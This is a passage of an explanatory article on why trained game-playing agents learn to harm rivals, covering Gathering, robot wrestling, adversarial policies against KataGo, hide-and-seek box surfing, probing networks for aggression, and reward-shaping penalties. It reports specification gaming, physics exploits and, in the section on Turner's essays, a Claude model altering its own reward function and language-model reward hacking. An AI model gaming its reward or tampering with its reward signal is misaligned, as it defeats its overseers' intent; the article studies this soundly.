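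What an agent learns also depends on the opponents it meets. Littman trained one ordinary Q-learner against an opponent that moved at random. It won 99.4 per cent of its games against random opponents, but only 26.1 per cent against a simple program that Littman wrote by hand. His other ordinary Q-learner, which had trained against a second learner, won 76.3 per cent against the same program. Littman puts this down to luck, because its defence happened to be perfect against that program. An agent that trains only against careless opponents will be rewarded for tricks that work only on them.

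### Rivals that shoot back

Retaliation reduces the gain from tagging a rival, but doesn't always erase it. In the earlier example, with 0.4 apples a step and a discount rate of 0.99, a tag gains the shooter a net 3.2 apples. If the rival returns after its 25 steps, spends 5 steps aiming, and removes the shooter for 25 steps in revenge, the net gain falls to about 0.8. It stays positive partly because the revenge comes later and so counts for less, and partly because the shooter has the apples to itself while the rival aims. If the rival takes revenge twice in a row, the first shot results in a net loss of about 0.9 apples.

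Q-learning can learn to avoid retaliation without any notion of revenge, because poor harvests after a tag lower the estimated value of tagging. But this requires the rival to shoot because the agent shot first. If the rival would have fired anyway, its shots are not a consequence of tagging it, and removing it even stops them for a while. The agents in Gathering had no memory, so they could not retaliate in this strict sense.

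The update also doesn't account for a slower kind of retaliation. Over thousands of episodes, an agent that keeps firing may teach its rival to fire, and both then harvest less. Because each agent treats the other as part of the environment, its estimates reflect the increased danger but not the fact that its own shooting caused it. Some later methods do account for an opponent's learning.

### Does the agent want the reward?

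Training favours whatever raises the score, but the agent it produces need not have a high score as its goal, according to Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher who wrote his doctorate on the theory of reinforcement learning. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that a reward makes certain ways of acting more likely in certain kinds of situation, and that the trained agent is the result of all those changes. He imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing as it dealt with the rubbish. Because the robot was not computing how to get the button pressed, the presses give it no particular tendency to seize the button.

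Turner accepts that training selects for agents that collect a lot of reward, but he denies that this is enough to make reward their aim. He compares training to evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes without making them care about doing so. Training that selects for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it. For example, if the goal in a training environment is the only red object, an agent that heads for red objects will do exactly as well as one that heads for the goal.

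In Gathering, the agent's rival appeared as a red square. An agent might learn to fire when removing its rival would leave it more apples, or it might learn to fire whenever there is red ahead. When apples are scarce, the two policies could earn nearly the same return, so training would do little to favor one over the other. DeepMind's experiment can't show which one its agents learned.

Turner later added a note limiting his argument to policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly, so it needs care when applied to DeepMind's agents, which were deep Q-networks. A Q-network predicts the future reward of each action, and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction, so it is fairly literal to say that the agent does what it predicts will bring the most reward. But the reward can change those predictions only during training. If the researchers stopped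 training and then made apples worthless, the agents would keep picking them and shooting each other over them as before.

For more capable systems, the question is open. Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied under Turner's essay that in a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world, choosing actions because they should lead to reward will tend to outperform trying to complete the task, so he expects training to select for reward-seeking. In a later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner distinguishes between finding an unintended way to score well, which language models often do, and pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. As evidence that models rarely pursue reward for its own sake, he cites an experiment by the AI company Anthropic in which its model Claude altered its own reward function in only 8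 of 33,000 trials. He nevertheless thinks such behavior is more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models, unlike an apple-gathering network with two layers of 32 units, already know what reward is when this kind of training begins.

The explanation of the shooting does not depend on who is right about this. It requires only that the agent tried firing, that firing raised its return against the opponents it met, and that the update strengthened firing for that reason. This is a weaker claim than saying that an agent will take up any move that raises its score, since it may never find many such moves. The explanation also allows for harm that does not raise the score. If an agent learned to fire at red squares in a poor field, and someone then froze its network and put it in a field with 2 apples a step, it would keep firing even though it would collect about 2.5 fewer apples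 for every tag.

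## What other ways of harming an opponent have trained agents found?

The agents in Gathering harmed each other with a beam that DeepMind's researchers had given them. In other experiments, the agents had no supplied weapon, just a body, some movable boxes or a board to play on, and a reward for winning. Several of them learned to win by making an opponent fall, crash or blunder.

### Knocking a rival over

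In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of simulated robots against each other in four contests. Some robots were humanoids and others four-legged "ants". At the end of each contest, the winner normally received a reward of 1000 and the loser −1000.

| Contest | How to win | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal | Reach the far side first | Both receive −1000 if neither arrives |
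| You Shall Not Pass | The runner has to get past the blocker | A blocker that stops the runner but has fallen over receives 0 |
| Sumo | Knock the opponent down or push it out of the ring | Both receive −1000 for a draw |
| Kick and Defend | Score a goal, or prevent one | A successful goalkeeper receives 500 extra for touching the ball and 500 for still standing |

A robot that moves at random almost never wins a race or scores a goal, so at first it would have had no wins to learn from. The researchers therefore added a reward at every step for basic movement, such as staying upright or walking towards the goal, and then phased it out:

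reward = α × (movement reward) + (1 − α) × (result of the contest, on the last step only)

The weight α fell steadily to zero over roughly the first 10 to 15 per cent of training. After that, only the result counted.

The movement reward included a penalty for hard contact, but it was far too small to prevent violence. A humanoid lost 0.0000005 times the square of the contact force, with each component of the force capped at 1, and gained 5 for staying upright. Even a thousand components at the cap would have reduced its reward by only 0.0005. The penalty also disappeared with the rest of the movement reward.

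Ants in Run to Goal learned to block their opponents and topple them with their legs. Humanoid wrestlers learned to head-butt each other. In one training run, a wrestler learned to charge and its opponent learned to step out of the way at the edge of the ring. Penalty takers darted left and right near the ball to fool the goalkeeper.

The robots received no specific reward for any of these moves. To test the effect of the movement reward, Bansal and colleagues trained other robots that received it throughout training. In sumo, those robots learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring, and they lost clearly to robots trained mostly on the match result.

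Knocking the opponent down is the aim in sumo, but in Run to Goal it is instrumental harm, because an ant gains nothing by toppling its rival unless it then reaches the goal. Officials would disqualify a human runner for this, but the simulation had no rule against contact. The researchers list toppling among the skills their robots acquired. They describe these behaviours from videos without counting them, and different training runs often produced different ones, so the experiment shows that training can find such moves but not how often it does.

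### Forcing a drone into a gate

A similar result has since appeared on real machines. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two small drones against each other in simulation and then raced them in an indoor hall without further training. A drone received 10 points for passing through a gate in the lead, 5 for passing through it behind its rival, and 50 for completing a lap first. On a track with six gates, a drone that led for a whole lap would earn 110 points and one that trailed throughout would earn 30, before a small deduction for sharp turns. A drone lost 2 points if it crashed out of the race and 0.1 for each step in contact with something, but it lost nothing if its rival crashed.

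In one real race, the drone that was slightly ahead took a wide line into a gate, forcing its rival to the outside, where the rival hit the gate frame. Pasumarti and colleagues present the move as a blocking strategy that emerged from competition. They illustrate one such block and do not say how often blocking ended in a collision, so the drone may have learned to defend its lead without learning to cause crashes.

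The drones also flew more cautiously once a rival was out of the race. A drone's top speed was 9.9 metres per second against a live opponent and 8.7 against a crashed one, and its speed at the final gate fell from 8.3 to 5.4. The researchers explain that once its rival has crashed, a drone will get the rewards for leading as long as it finishes, so it has no reason to take risks. A drone therefore gains more from a rival's crash than the extra points for leading, because it can also fly the rest of the race more safely.

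A badly flown drone could also harm its opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues raced their drone three times against one trained with a different reward, for progress along the track and for overtaking. The other drone flew poorly outside the simulator, but theirs crashed in all three races, twice with a clear lead. They attribute the crashes to the other drone behaving in ways that theirs had not met in training. The other drone had not learned to make its opponent crash, but an agent can learn to win in much the same way, by doing things its opponent has not met in training.

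### Winning by lying down

In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took the trained robots from the wrestling and running contests, froze their networks and trained a new opponent (the "adversary") against each one (the "victim"), much as Littman had done with his football players. The adversary received a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw. It trained for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's training.

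In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary learned to block the runner without ever standing up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched. The adversary won 86 per cent of its games, whereas a normal blocker won 47 per cent. (Under the original rewards a fallen blocker would have received nothing for this, but Gleave and colleagues counted any failure by the runner as a win for the blocker.)

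Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of their games, which suggests that strangeness alone did not confuse the runner. The researchers also tested a "masked" runner, which received a fixed, typical starting position in place of the adversary's real one. It won 99 per cent of its games against the same adversary. Seeing the adversary's posture therefore cut the runner's wins from 99 per cent to about 14, which comes close to the comparison that defines harm.

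Masking the runner was not a good defence in general, because the normal blocker beat the masked runner 78 per cent of the time. The attack also varied with the contest. In sumo, an adversary that lay down would have lost at once, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one victim fell over trying to tackle it, but against two others the kneeling adversary did worse than normal opponents. Adversaries did much worse against ants than against humanoids, perhaps because an ant has fewer joints it can use to confuse its opponent.

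When the researchers trained the runner further against the adversary, the adversary's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. They then trained a new adversary against the improved runner, and it won at least as often as the first one had. The runner no longer fell over at the sight of its opponent, so the new adversary, which also lay on the ground, learned to win by tripping it.

### Traps for a superhuman Go program

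Bansal and colleagues' robots were clumsy by human standards, so their weaknesses might have come from a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this by training an adversary against a frozen copy of KataGo, the Go program that receives a bonus for its lead. The adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player, and it learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network while searching ahead, which let it predict KataGo's replies.

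Their first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo had trained on, an area counts for a player only if no enemy stones are left in it. The adversary held one corner and left stones scattered in the area that KataGo controlled. KataGo passed without removing them, and the adversary then passed too and won on points. This worked in 99.9 per cent of games when KataGo played without searching ahead. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

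The researchers trained another adversary against the patched program. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo's network usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent. The adversary won 97.3 per cent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move, a measure of how many positions it examines. At that setting, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 36 of 50 games.

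The adversary beats KataGo but is a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs, whom KataGo can beat. Self-play had not prepared KataGo for the adversary, because a copy of KataGo would not normally play such weak moves. A Go expert on the research team learned the adversary's strategy from its games and used it to win more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

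KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the improved program at 4,096 visits. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. One was to train KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds. The other was to build a new Go program around a vision transformer, a different type of neural network from KataGo's. They trained fresh adversaries against each:

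| Defence | What the new adversary did | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Induced KataGo to give away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | Captured a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Captured a ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
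| A different type of network | Captured a ring on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

Each round of defence worked well against the attack that KataGo had just practised on. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them. But KataGo did not learn the general lesson that a ring can be captured, which amateurs learn easily. Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. The defences made KataGo harder to beat, and one adversary that won 81 per cent of games at 512 visits won 4 per cent at 4,096.

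All of this is legal play. Luring an opponent into a trap is an old part of Go, and a person who noticed the same weakness could fairly use it. Both research teams place the fault in the losing program. Their results matter for harm because rewarding an adversary for beating one particular opponent was enough for it to learn what that opponent could not handle. The adversary did not need to be good at Go, and nobody told it which weakness to look for.

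### Locking away the ramps

Agents can also affect a rival through the objects around it. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated area with walls, movable boxes and two ramps. Any agent could grab an object or lock it in place, and only the team that locked it could unlock it. For the first 96 of the 240 steps in a game, the seekers could not move and nobody received a reward. At each later step, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, while the seekers received the opposite. The rewards did not directly depend on the boxes or ramps.

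After about 25 million games, the hiders learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them. After another 75 million games, the seekers learned to climb in with a ramp. Within 10 million more, the hiders learned to take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there before the seekers could move.

Besides building a shelter to protect themselves, the hiders locked up the ramps so that the seekers could not use them. They did this while there was no reward to collect and benefited only later, when the seekers could not reach them. This is another case of instrumental harm, although it is hard to object to in a game where the two teams have opposite aims.

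Baker and colleagues expected the contest to end there. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers had found a flaw in the simulated physics. An agent could move itself whether or not it was touching the ground, and if it gripped a box while standing on it, the box moved too. The seekers took a box to one of the locked ramps, climbed onto the box from the ramp and rode it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box as well, though teams of one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock them all.

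This "box surfing" surprised the researchers, but they counted it as one of six stages of strategy rather than a failed experiment. They had foreseen that agents might leave the play area, and this was the only behaviour they penalised directly, with a penalty of 10.

### Crashing the opponent's program

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes a 1997 tournament in which students in a class at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs to play five-in-a-row, a version of noughts and crosses, on a board without edges. One entry, a neural network, won many games by choosing an extremely distant square at the start. Its opponents tried to enlarge their stored copy of the board to include that square, ran out of memory and crashed, so they forfeited.

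This player came from artificial evolution, not reinforcement learning. In artificial evolution, a computer scores each player in a population with a fitness function, such as the number of games it wins. It then copies the best players with small random changes, scores the copies and repeats. The method uses no reward after each step and no estimate of what an action is worth, and players need not learn during their games.

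In both methods, only the score decides what survives. A player that wins because its rival crashed leaves as many copies as one that wins by lining up five marks, just as a shot and a step forward go through the same update in Gathering. The trick was also easy to find because it took a single move. The network's output was presumably designed to handle a large board, but this design also let the player affect its rivals' memory.

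The story is a first-hand anecdote with no count of wins. Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection cannot show how often evolved or trained players behave this way.

### Which of these did the designers regard as faults?

The researchers' own judgements do not line up neatly with the division between harm that is part of the game, foul play and attacks from outside it:

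| What the agent did | Kind of harm | How the researchers regarded it |
|---|---|---|
| Knocked a wrestler down | Part of the game | A skill |
| Toppled a rival in a race | Foul play by human standards | A skill |
| Forced a drone into a gate frame | Arguably foul play | A strategy |
| Made a runner fall by lying down | Part of the game | A weakness in the runner |
| Trapped a Go program | Part of the game | A weakness in the program |
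| Locked ramps away from seekers | Part of the game | A strategy |
| Rode a box into a shelter | Part of the game, but through a flaw in the physics | An unexpected strategy |
| Crashed rival programs | Outside the game | A bug that evolution exposed |

None of these researchers treated harming the opponent as a fault. The faults they did identify were in the losing agent or the software. This is understandable, since most of the opponents were simulated and several of the teams wanted to see what competition would produce. Calling any of these moves foul play is therefore a judgement the researchers didn't make, based on how people play similar games.

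*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes offered as a sequel to Lehman and colleagues' paper, makes a different distinction. It separates systems that satisfy a badly chosen reward from systems that break a limit their developers thought would hold. By this distinction, the ant that topples its rival belongs in the first group, if one thinks a race should be free of contact. The box-surfing seekers and the five-in-a-row player belong in the second. A designer could deal with the ant by changing its reward, but the surest way to stop the five-in-a-row player would be to reject moves beyond a certain distance.

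The same collection includes aggression that nobody wants to remove. The poker program Libratus beat champion players in 2017 partly by making very large bets that top players did not use at the time. Dharna and colleagues count this among the successes, although it harmed Libratus's opponents. They argue that the same process produces both admired discoveries and unwanted exploits, so simply making an agent less inventive would remove some of both.

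## Does the agent recognise that its behaviour is aggressive?

A person who watches one robot topple another in a race, or one apple-gatherer shoot another, will readily call the behaviour aggressive. To say that the agent does not recognise this could mean any of three things:

- The reward has no term for aggression.
- The network has no internal feature for aggression, that is, no pattern of activity that appears when the agent is about to hurt a rival, by whatever means, and not otherwise.
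- The agent gives such a feature no weight of its own, so it neither seeks nor avoids hurting a rival except for the effect on its own return.

Anyone can read the reward function in Gathering and see that it rewards only collecting apples and has no term for aggression. But networks often learn to represent things that aren't in the reward, and only an experiment can show whether aggression is one of them. Whether the agent uses such a representation depends mostly on what training rewards.

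### Where the label came from

In Gathering, the word "aggressive" came from the researchers. Leibo and colleagues define cooperation and defection in general by two cut-offs on some measure of behaviour. If α is a policy's level of aggressiveness, then the policy

cooperates if α < α_c, and defects if α > α_d

where the researchers choose both cut-offs. For Gathering, they measured α by how often the agents fired, whether or not they hit anything. Suppose one agent fires ten times in a hundred steps and always misses, while another fires four times and tags its rival twice. The first agent has the higher score for aggressiveness and has harmed nobody.

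Choosing a better measure is difficult. *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* states that it is unclear which low-level actions are cooperative or selfish when agents play from images. The 2020 paper uses a program to sort the sequences of situations that untrained agents produce into groups, which people still have to name, and then uses these groups to train one cooperative and one selfish policy.

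Leibo and colleagues do not claim that their agents had aggressive feelings. They list factors psychologists use to explain why some people cooperate more than others, including trust, emotion, attention to future consequences and concern for other people's results. They write that their agents "do not have internal variables that directly correspond" to these factors. The discount rate perhaps comes closest, since it resembles attention to future consequences, but the researchers set it and the agent cannot change it.

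That remark describes how the researchers built the agents, which have no explicit model of the other players. Mirsky, Taylor and Yeoh point out in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) that most multi-agent learning methods also leave this out. A network trained without such a model can still form its own representation of an opponent if that helps it predict rewards.

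### How to read a concept from a network

The shooting game Quake III Arena has scripted opponents whose settings include AGGRESSION and VENGEFULNESS. Both rise from 0.1 for the weakest bots to 1.0 for the strongest. The numbers in a trained network aren't labelled like this, so researchers can't simply look up whether it represents a concept, and they often use a method called probing to find out.

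They let the trained agent play many games and record the activity of the network's units at each step. They also record the true answer to some question, such as "Will my rival be out of the game within ten steps?" Then they train a very simple classifier, the probe, to predict the answer from the activity:

probability of "yes" = σ(w · z + b)

Here z is the list of activities, w holds one weight for each unit, b is a constant, and σ converts the result to a value between 0 and 1. This training changes only w and b, not the agent's own network. If the probe predicts well in games that were not used to train it, the activity contains the answer in a form that is easy to read. For an agent from Gathering, z could be the activities of the 32 units in the last hidden layer.

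A probe may score well only because the answer is already obvious from the network's input. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) therefore compares each probe with one that reads the input directly and one that reads an untrained network with random weights. A probe's score indicates that the agent learned something only if it is higher than both.

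A bad score can also mislead, because a probe can miss a concept that the network does represent. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts how researchers probed a network trained on the board game Othello for the state of each square. Simple linear probes like the one above had high error rates, while slightly more complex probes reduced the error to 1.7 per cent. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains that other researchers later succeeded with linear probes by viewing the network's activity in a suitable coordinate system.

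### Flags and tags

In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) probed agents that DeepMind had trained to play capture the flag in a modified version of Quake III Arena. Two teams each try to carry the other's flag back to their own base. Tagging an opponent makes it drop any flag it is carrying and sends it back to its base after a delay.

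The researchers wrote 40 yes/no questions about the state of the game, such as "Do I have the flag?", and asked each one about five moments between the recent past and the near future. Nobody had trained the agents to answer them. The probe scored 91 per cent on whether both flags were lying away from their bases, compared with 70 per cent for an agent trained with a simpler method. (The score is the chance that the probe rates a random "yes" situation above a random "no" situation, so guessing would give 50 per cent.) One neuron was active if and only if the agent's teammate was holding a flag.

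The agents learned about the flags first and about tagging later, so the network came to represent facts about attacks on opponents. But representing facts about the state of the game cannot show whether the network groups tagging with other ways of hurting an opponent, especially since tagging was the only attack the agents had.

Unlike the apple-gatherers, these agents were rewarded directly for attacking. Each one started with a positive reward for tagging an opponent, which was treated as one more rewarded event, like picking up a flag. A second process then adjusted the rewards for tagging and twelve other events so that the agents won more matches. The reward for tagging doubled during training.

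DeepMind changed the look of the game to make it less violent but kept its mechanics. Players carry a "disc gadget" that works like the original game's railgun, and *Capture the Flag* (2019), a blog post by the researchers, calls tagging a "tactical action". A spectator might well find the same shot more violent in the original game, but it has the same effect on the shooter's score in both versions.

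### Threats in chess

Chess has a more varied set of harmful acts. AlphaZero was trained without any human games. McGrath and colleagues probed its network for a wide range of human chess concepts. For most concepts, they trained each probe on 100,000 positions from human games. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program, and wrote 116 others themselves.

Several of these concepts involve damage to either side. The probes could at least partly read whether AlphaZero could capture the opponent's queen, whether the opponent was threatening checkmate on the next move, and how Stockfish would score the threats on the board. Many concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 steps into the million-step training run, then quickly became readable.

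The researchers also asked which concepts mattered to AlphaZero's judgement of a position. They took six of Stockfish's scores, including those for threats, king safety and the value of the pieces, and looked for the weights that best reproduced AlphaZero's estimate of the result. The weight for threats grew during training, while the weight for imbalance, a score for the mix of pieces on each side, ended near zero. Probes could read information about imbalance in the network's early layers but not in the last shared layer. A network can therefore contain a concept that has almost no bearing on its evaluation, so finding a feature for aggression would not show that it affects the network's evaluation.

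AlphaZero's concepts need not match human ones either. As it grew stronger, its representation of threats became more like Stockfish's and then less like it. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) looked for concepts in AlphaZero that human players lack. The researchers checked that they could teach each concept to another AI agent, then gave four leading grandmasters puzzles based on the concepts. A game-playing network might group harmful moves in useful ways that no person would think of, and a probe for the human idea of aggression could miss those groups.

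### From reading a feature to changing it

All of this evidence is correlational, as McGrath and colleagues say of their own method. To find out whether an agent uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the agent acts differently.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each square on the board, their probes could read whether the agent would later step onto it, and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it. They then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one.

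| Change to the plan | Agent takes the long route | With random weights instead |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own path | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The path of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

(The ranges cover the network's three layers.)

So the agent's internal plan guides its moves. Sokoban has only one player, but the same method could work for features that represent other players. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind most language models, as they predicted agents that interact with one another. The networks encoded a separate belief about each agent, and the researchers could alter one without altering the rest.

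### What a network has reason to encode

These findings suggest that networks encode what helps them predict and win. For instance, a program that plays rummy cannot see its opponent's cards, but it plays better if it can guess them. *IRumAI* (2026) reports that a probe could predict the opponent's cards from such a program's network somewhat better than card counting could, presumably because the network used information about which cards the opponent took and discarded.

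Useful features are more likely to appear in a network, but they don't always. *SkyNet* (2026) probed an agent for another card game and found no information about the total of the opponent's hidden cards in the ordinary version of its network. A weak trace appeared only after the developers added extra prediction tasks to the training.

An agent trained to gather apples benefits when its network represents "my rival is about to be removed", because otherwise the network will poorly predict how many apples the agent will collect. A feature representing "this is wrong" would not improve those predictions. If two shots earn the shooter the same number of apples, the correct prediction is the same for both, even if a human referee would call one fair and the other foul.

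Whether an agent predicts that its action will leave a rival worse off depends partly on its reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a network that predicts its own return also predicts its rival's, with the sign reversed. In DeepMind's apple-gathering game, where each agent is rewarded only for its own score, the rival's harvest matters to the agent only because it affects how many apples are left. Recognising harm would also require comparing what happened to the rival with what would have happened otherwise, which the apple-gathering agents never had to do. Richens and colleagues argue that an agent trained only on actual outcomes cannot reliably avoid harm in general, because it never has to make this comparison.

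Training therefore gives an agent no reason to value or avoid harm for its own sake, although it could produce something similar by accident. For example, a gatherer might learn to fire at any red square, even when this meant collecting fewer apples. Its network would be responding to the colour red, even if the agent appeared to enjoy fighting. If someone recoloured its rival green, the agent might stop shooting, even though the rival would be just as easy to harm.

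### A test for a single agent

An experiment could show whether a particular agent has a general feature for harming its rival. It would need a mixed-motive game, where harming the rival and doing well can come apart. It would also need several unlike ways of doing harm, each paired with a harmless act that looks similar:

| Harmful act | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| Tagging the rival with a beam | Firing the beam at empty ground |
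| Pushing a box across the rival's only path to the apples | Pushing a box across a path nobody uses |
| Trapping the rival in a net (the new weapon) | Throwing the net at empty ground |

A researcher would label the acts by running the game twice from the same saved position, once with the act and once with the agent standing still. If the rival gathers less in the first run, the act was harmful. The researcher would train a probe on the beam and the boxes, then teach the agent to use the net and apply the same probe without retraining it. If the probe picked out harmful uses of the net much better than it did when applied to the raw picture or an untrained network, the agent would have a feature that covers harm by different means.

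The probe might instead have learned to detect events that benefit the agent, because harming a rival often does. The test should therefore include harm that leaves the agent with fewer apples, such as tagging a rival when apples are plentiful, and gains that harm nobody, such as when a rival wanders off by itself. The researcher could then weaken the feature, as Bush and colleagues altered their agent's plans. If attacks with the beam, the boxes and the net all became rarer while the agent gathered apples as well as before, the feature would be helping to cause them.

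To test whether harm itself affects the agent's choices, apart from its effect on return, a researcher would collect situations in which a harmful action and a harmless one lead to the same return. If only return affects its choices, the agent should show no consistent preference between them. A steady preference for the harmless action across all three kinds of attack would be the nearest thing to recognising that aggression is bad, though some other difference between the actions could also explain it.

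Researchers can look for concepts in an agent's activity without choosing them in advance. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained a second network to re-express a game agent's activity as a small number of active features, then compared those features with human concepts. The same technique might reveal a feature for harm, or several narrower ones, that nobody had thought to look for.

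Nobody appears to have published such a test on a game-playing agent. Jaderberg and colleagues' probes covered only one weapon, and Bush and colleagues' agent had no one to harm. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) says that research on the inner workings of agents is still limited to toy environments and static settings. An apple-gathering agent should still be simple enough to test, since its whole network has only 64 hidden units.

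## How can a penalty stop an agent from harming its opponents?

Training strengthens whatever raises an agent's return, so designers try to make harmful moves lower it. They do this with a penalty, a negative reward for an event they want less of, such as a tag or a collision. But one common way of adding rewards and penalties cannot remove a harmful strategy if that strategy is the best one the agent has.

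### A fine that the agent gets back

Designers often give an agent small extra rewards along the way to help it learn faster, which researchers call shaping. Bansal and colleagues, for example, rewarded their wrestling robots for staying upright. But shaping can also teach an agent behaviour its designers didn't want. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm taught an agent to ride a simulated bicycle and rewarded it for progress towards a goal. The agent learned to ride in circles, because it collected the reward each time it came closer and lost nothing when it moved away.

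Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known "bugs" in shaping to the form of the extra reward, and described a form that avoids them. The designer gives every situation s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising situations. An agent that takes action a in situation s and arrives in s′ then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

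F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potential-based shaping rewards the agent for moving to a situation with a higher potential and penalizes it for moving back, so riding in circles brings no net gain.

It also leaves the best policy unchanged, for a reason that takes only a few lines to prove. Suppose the agent passes through the situations s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. With discounting, its extra rewards add up to

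[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel and leave only −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. If the game ends, this requires the final situation to have a potential of zero. If the game goes on forever, discounting shrinks the leftover term to zero, provided the potentials stay within fixed limits. Shaping therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount, and whichever policy was best before is still best.

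Designers usually welcome this guarantee. But if the best policy includes shooting the rival, shaping preserves the shooting too.

In the apple field, for example, suppose a designer tries to discourage tagging by assigning a potential of −10 to every situation in which the rival is out of the game and 0 to all others. At a discount rate of 0.99, an agent that tags its rival loses reward worth 9.9 apples immediately. It then gains 0.1 on each of the next 24 steps, while the rival is still out, and 10 when the rival returns. Discounted back to the moment of the tag, these gains are worth 2.1 and 7.8 apples, which add up to 9.9 and cancel the whole penalty.

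Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an unshaped agent whose estimates started out higher or lower by the potential. In the apple field, the shaped agent learns as if it had initially undervalued an empty field by ten apples. Training corrects such errors, so the protection fades with more training. The shaping can still delay the discovery of tagging, and an agent whose training stops early may never discover it.

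According to *Calculus on MDPs* (2022), potential-based shaping is also the only kind of added reward that preserves the best policies however the environment behaves. Any other penalty will change which policy is best in some environments. A designer who wants to eliminate a harmful strategy needs a penalty that changes the best policy, but a change of this kind also led the cyclist to ride in circles.

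Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko extended the guarantee to games with several players in 2011. The usual standard in these games is a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only its own. If the other players keep their policies fixed, the remaining player faces an ordinary single-player problem, so the proof above applies. Shaping doesn't change that player's best reply, so it doesn't change the equilibria.

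Shaping can still influence which equilibrium the players reach. That could help in a Stag Hunt, where mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibria. But Leibo and colleagues mostly found Prisoner's Dilemmas in Gathering. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the payoff table, so shaping cannot steer the players towards a better one.

### How large a penalty has to be

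A penalty that the agent does not get back can make tagging unprofitable, if it is large enough. In the earlier example, with 0.4 apples a step and a discount rate of 0.99, a tag gained the shooter a net 3.2 apples, counted from the moment it started to aim. A penalty for the tag arrives five steps later and so counts for slightly less. To turn the tag into a loss, it has to satisfy

0.99⁵ × penalty > 3.2

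which means a penalty of more than about 3.4 apples. If a tagged rival stays out for 50 steps instead of 25, the shooter has longer alone in the field, and the penalty has to exceed about 6.9. A designer who set the penalty at 5 and later lengthened the removal would bring the shooting back without touching the reward.

The software may also fail to notice some tags. If it misses them at random, the agent pays only part of the penalty on average, so the penalty has to grow to make up for it:

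| Share of tags detected | Smallest penalty if the rival is out for 25 steps | Smallest penalty if the rival is out for 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4 | 6.9 |
| Half | 6.8 | 13.7 |
| One in four | 13.7 | 27.5 |

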